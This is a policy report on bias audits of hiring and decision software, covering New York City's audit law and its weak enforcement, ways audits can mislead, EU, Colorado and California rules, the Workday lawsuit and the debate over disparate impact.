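Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits that 31 organisations had published by November 2024. Of these, 53 percent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386. Much of the difference may come from counting audits rather than ratios, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53 percent.

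All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. In 41 percent of the results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern.

Many of the apparently good results may be misleading. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To see how much this could matter, the researchers took each group in turn and supposed that every applicant of unknown background belonged to it and that the software had rejected them all. On that deliberately extreme assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

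The audits also contained basic errors and gaps:

- In 54 percent of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1. That can't happen if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, as the rules require.
- In 86 percent, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the software, which the law requires employers to publish.
- Of the 25 reports from 2023, they could find a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires an audit every year.

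Some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't seem to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed software even when the auditor lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

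Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stricter rules on hiring software. They have published their data and code, so anyone who suspects a slant can check the figures.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". City staff had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's team found at least 17 potential problems when it reviewed the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems concerned the quality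 of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits. The city was therefore checking companies that had at least tried to comply, and not those that had posted nothing.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find the rest, and it received very few. The comptroller's team tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's helpline, and 75 percent of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would probably uncover few violations, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone whether the law required an audit.

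The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better call routing and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. The city will probably handle complaints better, but an employer that publishes nothing still faces little risk of enforcement.

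### How an audit can mislead

An audit can follow all of New York's audit rules and still be misleading. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The simplest way to get a better result is to choose the data. The city lets an employer limit an audit to a particular period or region, though the audit should explain why. Suppose software selects 50 percent of men and 39 percent of women in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.78, and 200 of each apply every quarter. By chance, about 41 percent of quarters will show a ratio of at least 0.80. The chance that at least one of four quarters does so is:

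1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88

An employer that picks its best quarter will therefore usually have one that passes.

Employers can also borrow data. An audit may combine applicants from many employers that use the same software, and an employer may rely on it if it contributed some of its own data or is using the software for the first time. The city's guidance sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the employers to be filling similar jobs. In this invented example, one employer contributes 1 percent of the data:

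| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 125 of 250 (50%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 0.60 |
| All the others | 12,375 of 24,750 (50%) | 11,880 of 24,750 (48%) | 0.96 |
| Published audit | 12,500 of 25,000 (50%) | 11,955 of 25,000 (48%) | 0.96 |

The employer could comply with the law by posting the last row on its website, and readers couldn't tell that the employer's own ratio was 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of HireVue's interview and assessment software on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. All the duplicates were in audits by DCI Consulting. Pooling, which the rules allow, may explain the duplicates, but readers can't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit.

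If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, and the city has set no requirements for it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. A test on random scores will show roughly equal results for every group, regardless of how the software treats real people.

An audit can reach the wrong answer even with complete and accurate data if it uses the wrong threshold. When software gives scores instead of yes-or-no recommendations, the law requires the audit to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers often interview only the top few. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews the top 200 and they include 130 men and 70 women, the impact ratio for interviews, which matters more to applicants, is 0.54.

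Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, an exclusion that mostly affected Indigenous groups. Small samples give unreliable ratios, but the rule applies even when the sample isn't small. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, auditors could leave out a group of 1,900 people.

The last problem is that the employer or vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor. The city bars auditors who work for or have a financial interest in either company, or who helped develop or use the software. But it doesn't approve auditors or stop a client from replacing a strict one with a lenient one, which Gerchick and colleagues call "opinion shopping". Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found fabricated data from both regulated companies and their auditors.

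There is less evidence that auditors of hiring tools falsify results. In the interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, so some auditors do find problems and tell their clients. The client's power to keep those findings private may therefore be a bigger weakness than dishonest auditing.

### What each kind of access can reveal

A tester's access limits what even an honest test can find:

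| Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Large gaps in the totals the operator chose to publish | Gaps within single jobs, and mistakes in how the auditor counted |
| Test queries, in which the tester submits invented cases | Decisions that change when only a name or another detail changes | Gaps among real applicants, and how staff use the scores |
| Remote analysis, in which the tester's code runs on the operator's computers and only results leave | Gaps by job, threshold and combination of traits | Records the operator left out, and errors that show up only when someone reads a file |
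| Full data under contract | All of these gaps, plus faulty records and badly chosen labels | Little, if the data is complete, but the contract may forbid publication |

More detailed data isn't always more useful to an auditor if it has been altered to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They compared what an auditor could learn from totals, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. Removing or anonymising parts of the individual records could make estimates of the gap between groups badly wrong, even though measuring that gap is one of the simplest tasks in auditing.

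For a simple question, accurate totals may therefore be more useful than distorted records. An operator could give the auditor the number of true and false positives and negatives in each group, with a little random noise added to each number. Adding or removing one person changes these counts by at most one, so the noise can hide any individual without changing a large group's rates much. But an auditor can use totals to answer only the questions someone anticipated. An auditor who has totals by race and by sex can't work out the results for Black women.

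Another option is synthetic data, artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. The software that creates them can leave out unusual cases, and people from minorities are more likely to be among them. A bias test on such data could therefore miss bias against minorities.

Remote analysis seems the best compromise for most outside tests, because the tester can follow up on surprising results without taking anyone's records away. Gerchick and colleagues suggest extending it to the model, so that the auditor could run any test through an online connection without seeing the model's internal settings, which vendors regard as trade secrets. The auditor would still need to check that the operator had supplied all its records, for example by comparing the number of applicants in the data with the number in the operator's other systems.

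Hired auditors often struggle to get data. The New York law puts its duties on employers, but the vendor usually holds the training data and runs the model, so the employer and its auditor may be unable to examine either. Outsiders are in an even weaker position because a company can end their access or threaten them. Zaccour and colleagues recount that the research group AlgorithmWatch had to stop a study of Instagram's algorithm under pressure from Meta, Instagram's owner.

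### The case for private audits, and how to improve them

Connecticut's new law on hiring software, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers still have a reason to test voluntarily, because Connecticut courts may consider their bias testing in discrimination cases.

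There are good arguments for keeping audits. Before the law, the public had almost no figures on commercial hiring software, and many of the 116 audits report low ratios. A hired auditor can get access by contract that a journalist would spend years fighting for. Private auditors also have skills that the city's enforcement staff lacked.

Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their software does. One employer told them it had stopped using such software for New York jobs to comply with the law. Dropping the software doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination, because the people who replace it may be more biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to test them.

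Most of the failures also come from how New York wrote and enforced its law, so a better law could avoid them. The most important change would be to stop letting employers decide whether they are covered. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before using the software. With both changes, an employer that used such a system without an audit would clearly be breaking the law.

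The agency should then publish every audit in one public repository and keep the old ones. Employers in New York sometimes replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two. A fixed, machine-readable format should include:

- the software's name and version, and the date the employer began using it
- how much of the data came from this employer, and for which jobs
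- the threshold the employer really uses
- selection rates for applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and the range of impact ratios that their absence allows.

A minimum impact ratio is harder to justify. It would give audits force, but employers would have more reason to manipulate results near the threshold, and a ratio can't show whether a difference has a legitimate cause. It would be better to require a written explanation and a search for alternatives whenever the ratio falls below 0.8. Lawmakers could also encourage honesty by promising not to use published audits against employers, but this would take evidence away from the applicants who need it most.

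Auditors need standards too. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, proposes that they judge systems against criteria fixed in advance, which would make it harder to pass a system on weak evidence. The criteria have to be broad, because auditors tend to do only what the law requires. Nearly every New York audit covered only the groups the law names. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate these audits, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) they list the range of groups covered, data quality and the choice of metrics among the problems that other cities should address.

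Gerchick and colleagues mention licensing or accreditation as ways to protect auditors' independence. These would help remove incompetent auditors, but the client would still choose among the rest. The agency could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee on employers, so that a strict auditor would not lose business.

Researchers and journalists would still need to check the auditors, as they did in New York. EU law has begun to require audits of large online platforms, but Zaccour and colleagues note that such rules tend to leave out the systems public services use to make decisions about people. Lawmakers could extend access to those systems by letting researchers analyze them remotely, penalizing those who misuse personal data and protecting those who follow the rules from lawsuits. Access shouldn't depend on the operator approving the research question, because the operators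 with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

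## Public bodies that could carry out the oversight

A hired auditor sees only what the client allows, and journalists may spend years asking for the code. A public body can have the legal power to demand it. To oversee decision systems properly, a body needs five powers:

1. learning that a system exists
2. obtaining data on the people it scores and what happened to them
3. testing the system, or making the operator test it
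4. stopping it
5. securing redress for the people it has harmed

Few bodies have all five. In the case of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, lawyers spotted the problem, the national statistics office supplied the data, Algorithm Audit ran the test, a minister halted the algorithm, and a court and the ministry dealt with redress.

### What existing bodies can do

Powers differ between countries, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

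| Body | What it can usually do | What it usually can't do | A real action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Demand records, ban a use of personal data and impose fines | Award compensation, or act on bias if the operator has followed privacy law | In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using nationality to pick out risky childcare benefit claims |
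| Equality body | Hear complaints and judge whether a practice discriminates | Inspect software or, in many countries, enforce its own opinions | The Netherlands' human rights institute found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination |
| Sector regulator | Inspect the firms it supervises without waiting for a complaint | Look outside its own industry | A US regulator used estimates of borrowers' race in a case that cost a car lender $98 million |
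| Public audit office | Examine public bodies' records | Order changes, or investigate most private companies | Rotterdam's audit office warned that using low literacy as a proxy could skew the city's fraud scores |
| Court | Order an operator to stop, and award compensation | Start a case itself | A Dutch court barred DUO from using evidence from its discriminatory checks |

For most of these bodies, the hardest part of oversight is finding out that a system exists. Equality bodies and courts rely on complaints from people who may not know that software scored them. Even the Dutch data protection authority lacks a full list of systems, because the national register is incomplete.

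Audit offices do better than bodies that wait for complaints because they can open an investigation on their own, as New York State's comptroller did with New York City's hiring audits. But they can only recommend changes, so another body has to act on their findings.

Courts can stop a system that outsiders have been unable to test. In 2020 a court in The Hague ended the Dutch government's use of SyRI, which combined data from many agencies to look for welfare fraud, because the law behind it didn't protect privacy well enough. The government never disclosed the risk model, so the case didn't settle whether SyRI was biased.

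### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers most of the five powers in one law. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The duties that matter most for bias are:

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Developer | Examine training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them |
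| Impact assessment | Public bodies, companies providing public services, lenders that score credit, and life and health insurers | Before first use, describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them and how they can complain |
| Monitoring after sale | Developer | Collect performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents, which include breaches of discrimination law |
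| Oversight in use | Operator | Assign trained staff to supervise the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it seems to endanger people's rights |

These duties have gaps. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software doesn't have to do the impact assessment, even though hiring is on the high-risk list. For most uses, only the developer checks whether its system complies before it goes on sale. The minimum period for keeping logs is also short. A lender may not know for two years which of its borrowers will default, and the records of how it scored them could be gone by then.

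Each member state appoints authorities to enforce the Act. They can demand documents and training data, order a developer to fix or withdraw a system, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules. But each country decides to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies, so a welfare agency may face no fine. The 2026 amendment also expanded the enforcement role of the European Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick.

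Equality bodies have a supporting role. They can obtain the documents that the Act requires developers and operators to keep. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system discriminates, they can ask the enforcement authority to organise a technical test. This could help a lot because equality bodies understand discrimination law but rarely have staff who can examine a model. Separate EU directives required member states to give these bodies minimum powers and resources by June 2026.

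The Act is weakest on redress. Anyone can complain to the authority, and people can ask an operator to explain some high-risk decisions, but the Act provides no compensation, so people have to seek it under national discrimination or privacy law.

### A delay, and a standard that isn't finished

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Equality bodies therefore have a right to documents that, in most cases, the law does not yet require anyone to write.

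The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless someone later changes their design significantly. The delay therefore gives developers 16 more months to release exempt systems. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could use an exempt hiring tool for much longer.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires developers to look for bias but doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Standards are supposed to supply that detail, and a developer that follows an officially recognised one can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. The standard on bias may therefore have more influence than the Act on what developers test.

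Its draft is called prEN 18283. A joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is writing it. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, assigns the work to a group on "engineering aspects" and gives a start date of November 2024. It lists a draft dated November 2026, though this may be the planned publication date. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* names Patrick Bezombes of France as a convenor, the leader of a drafting group.

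A draft still has to go through public comment and a vote, and the Commission has to accept the result before it has legal effect. A related standard on risk management is further along. Its drafters finished a text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of public comment, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation.

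*Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies should do this work, on grounds of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. Deciding how much inequality is acceptable is a political choice, and engineers on a committee have no mandate to make it. The draft's scope gives some support to this worry, because it includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. The American health care software could have passed a standard that checked only against the developer's specification, because it predicted costs as its developer intended. The word "includes" means the final text may go further.

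### The retreat of US federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so federal oversight has depended on agencies applying older civil rights laws. In a joint statement in April 2024, the Justice Department and other agencies promised to apply those laws to automated systems.

President Trump reversed course a year later, issuing an executive order in April 2025 that required agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The EEOC, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, then told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had pursued the $98 million case against the car lender, began the process of removing disparate impact from its lending rules. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact by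 organisations that receive federal money.

The administration also opposed state laws. Another executive order, in December 2025, set up an AI Litigation Task Force, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that a federal proposal in July also singled out Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", although the state had already repealed it.

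The EEOC's proposal to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule would continue the federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an agency can't repeal a statute, so as of December 2026 workers can still sue over it. States can also enforce their own laws. But workers have mostly lost the federal investigators who could demand an employer's records on their behalf. Agencies still pursue intentional discrimination, though bias in software is rarely intentional.

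### Colorado's repealed duty to prevent discrimination

In 2024 Colorado passed the state law closest to the EU's approach. It would have required developers and operators of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Operators would also have had to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments.

Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. The state's own attorney general, Phil Weiser, called it "really problematic" in August 2025, a remark that xAI (2026) quoted in its complaint against him. Legislators first postponed the law to June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing worries about overregulation and says that the new text follows the recommendations of a bipartisan committee. According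 to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced the bill on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessment, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) summarises it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps a set of duties about information and appeals, which apply to decisions from 1 January 2027:

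- Developers must tell operators what the software is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, and its known limits.
- Operators must tell people that they use the software.
- After a refusal or other bad outcome, the operator has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it.
- The person can correct factual errors in their data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
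- Both companies must keep records for three years that show they complied.

These duties help with the first of the five powers, because people will learn that software was involved. They do little for testing, because nobody has to compare groups and the records needn't include selection rates by race or sex. The right to correct data doesn't cover scores or predictions, so someone whom pymetrics turned down because of how they played a game would have very little to correct.

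The exemptions are also wide. A welfare agency using a model like Rotterdam's could argue that the exemption for fraud prevention applies. A simple scoring spreadsheet like the one Dutch municipalities used would probably be exempt if staff had to analyse the results. Hospitals in the state are exempt from nearly all the duties except in hiring, so the law wouldn't have covered the health care software that underestimated Black patients' needs. Insurers count as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law that bans unfair discrimination by their models.

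Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a violation can be fixed, the company usually gets 60 days to fix it before facing a lawsuit. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. That may be enough to answer complaints, but it won't pay for anyone to look for violations.

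The law's liability rules could matter more than the notices. In a lawsuit under existing discrimination law, a court must now divide liability between developer and operator according to fault. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Vendors could otherwise use such terms to shift all the risk to their customers, so the change gives vendors a stronger reason to test their products.

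### The lawsuit and the unfinished rules

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. It argued that the discrimination provisions would force developers to rework their models' outputs to fit the state's views, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Its claims rest on free speech, equal protection, due process and limits on states' power over interstate commerce. The state agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and a magistrate judge approved the pause. It protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports.

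The case survived the repeal and was still pending in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). The agreement gives xAI 28 days to renew its request after the state issues its final rules, including rules under a replacement law. If the attorney general issues them on the last permitted day, 1 January 2027, xAI will have until late January. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the suit could delay the new law. But xAI now has less to challenge, because the duty it objected to most is gone. It would have to argue that telling people about the software is itself an unconstitutional burden.

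The rules will also determine how easily operators can avoid the law, which applies only if the software "materially influences" a decision. In an October draft, the attorney general proposed to presume such influence whenever the decision-maker looked at the software's output and then decided the same way. The operator could rebut that presumption, for example by showing that staff had independently reviewed substantial information.

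The US Chamber of Commerce objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, points out that a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer independently would trigger it. That's true, but only the operator knows how its staff reached their decisions, so it makes sense for the operator to provide the evidence. New York City left employers to judge whether its hiring law covered them, and most of those that replied to researchers said it didn't. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other organisations in asking Colorado for stronger rules.

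### California and the Workday case

California's civil rights regulations on hiring software have been in force since October 2025. They apply the state's ban on job discrimination, including disparate impact, to automated decision systems, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They don't require a bias test, but if someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer ran one, how good it was and what the employer did about the results.

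A separate set of California privacy rules begins on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

| | Colorado | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including non-profits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, or that handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or that earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data |
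| Which software | Any whose output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor | Only software that substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Which decisions | Jobs, housing, education, finance, health care, insurance and public benefits | Jobs, housing, education, finance and health care |
| How people can contest a decision | Correct their data and ask for a human review | Opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards, with exceptions |

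A California employer can avoid the privacy rules by having someone with real authority review each result. This review may be worthwhile, but it may also be hard for outsiders to verify. Under a more promising exception, an employer needn't offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software does this without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants to rely on this exception has a good reason to test the software for bias.

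A major lawsuit about hiring software is also under way in California. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. He says Workday discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026), and blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating.

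The case matters because Workday is a vendor, and discrimination law mainly covers employers. In 2024 the court allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026. Workday now faces allegations of disability discrimination and of breaking California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*.

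Workday argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge called this "odd" because it would instead expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. These rulings decide only which claims can go ahead, not whether the software is biased.

### Is disparate impact a sound standard?

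Critics say that under a rule against unequal results, an employer that fears a lawsuit over its hiring rates may quietly select people by race until the rates look safe, which is itself discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a 2009 Supreme Court case that the rule puts "a racial thumb on the scales". The Justice Department's equal protection claim against Colorado reflects a similar worry. Colorado's 2024 law was easy for critics to attack because it exempted software used to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

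Defenders reply that the law doesn't ban every gap. Suppose a warehouse employer tests 100 men and 100 women on lifting and on accuracy, and applicants have to pass both parts:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the lifting test | 80% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Pass the accuracy test | 75% | 72% | 0.96 |
| Pass both | 60% | 36% | 0.60 |

The overall ratio is well below 0.80, so the employer has to explain it. If the job involves heavy lifting and no fairer test works as well, the employer can keep the test and the gap is lawful. If forklifts do the lifting, the employer should drop that part of the test, and the ratio rises to 0.96 without anyone getting special treatment. The critics fear that the employer will skip this analysis and just pass 12 more women, which brings the ratio to exactly 0.80.

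The record contains evidence for both sides. The strongest evidence for the standard is that an intent-based rule would have missed some of the worst cases. Neither DUO's risk score nor the American health care software used origin or race, and neither case shows any sign of intent to discriminate. In the health care case, a better label removed most of the disparity without a quota.

But the pressure that critics describe is real. Both pymetrics and Amsterdam adjusted their models to make the results more equal, and free software now makes the shortcut easy by setting a separate threshold for each group.

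Disparate impact seems a sound way to find problems but a poor numerical target. The quota argument is strongest where a regulator treats a ratio of 0.80 as a pass mark, and much weaker where a low ratio only requires the operator to show why it needs the practice and whether a fairer one would work. If the standard were abandoned, nobody could legally challenge a system like DUO's without proving that its designers meant to discriminate.

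### Duties in advance or liability afterwards

The other dispute is about timing. Businesses often argue that discrimination is already illegal, so the law should punish it when it happens rather than make every operator fill in forms. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no figures on what even its narrower rules would cost, and asks for at least another year to prepare. The cost complaint is fair, since a small lender may have to pay as much for a test as a large one. Under Colorado law, anyone can request a cost-benefit analysis within five days after proposed rules are published, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

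Duties that apply before any harm occurs can also fail. New York's law produced few published audits, and Amsterdam's model passed its official reviews but then failed in the pilot. A company that has completed every required form may also look less blameworthy in court than it is.

Liability deters companies only if they think they are likely enough to get caught. Suppose that fixing a biased tool would cost an employer $100,000 and losing a discrimination case would cost it $2 million. The employer would expect to save money by fixing the tool only if it thought it had more than a 5 percent chance of losing such a case. Rejected applicants rarely know how the software treated other people, so many employers could reasonably put the chance lower.

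Lawsuits are also slow. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court was still deciding which claims could proceed, and employers had kept using the software.

Repairing harm can cost far more than testing for it. Just running DUO's compensation scheme will cost about €40 million, enough to pay for about 75 projects like Amsterdam's Smart Check. On these figures, careful testing is worth its cost if it prevents one failure like DUO's in every 75 systems. The comparison is very rough, because DUO's failure was unusually large and testing doesn't catch everything. Most systems affect far fewer people, and spending this much on testing some of them would be a waste.

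The record therefore supports imposing duties in advance on systems that score many people and can do them serious harm, especially in government, where a benefit claimant can't go to a competitor. For a small employer with a few dozen applicants, a bias test would reveal little, and notice plus liability may be enough. Liability also works better when some duties apply in advance, because a court needs records of whom the software selected. Even without a duty to prevent discrimination, Colorado could have required operators to keep selection rates by group at modest cost. From January 2028, its attorney general must report each year on lawsuits filed and chances given to fix violations. Those reports will show how the state enforces its notice rules, but not whether the software treats people equally.
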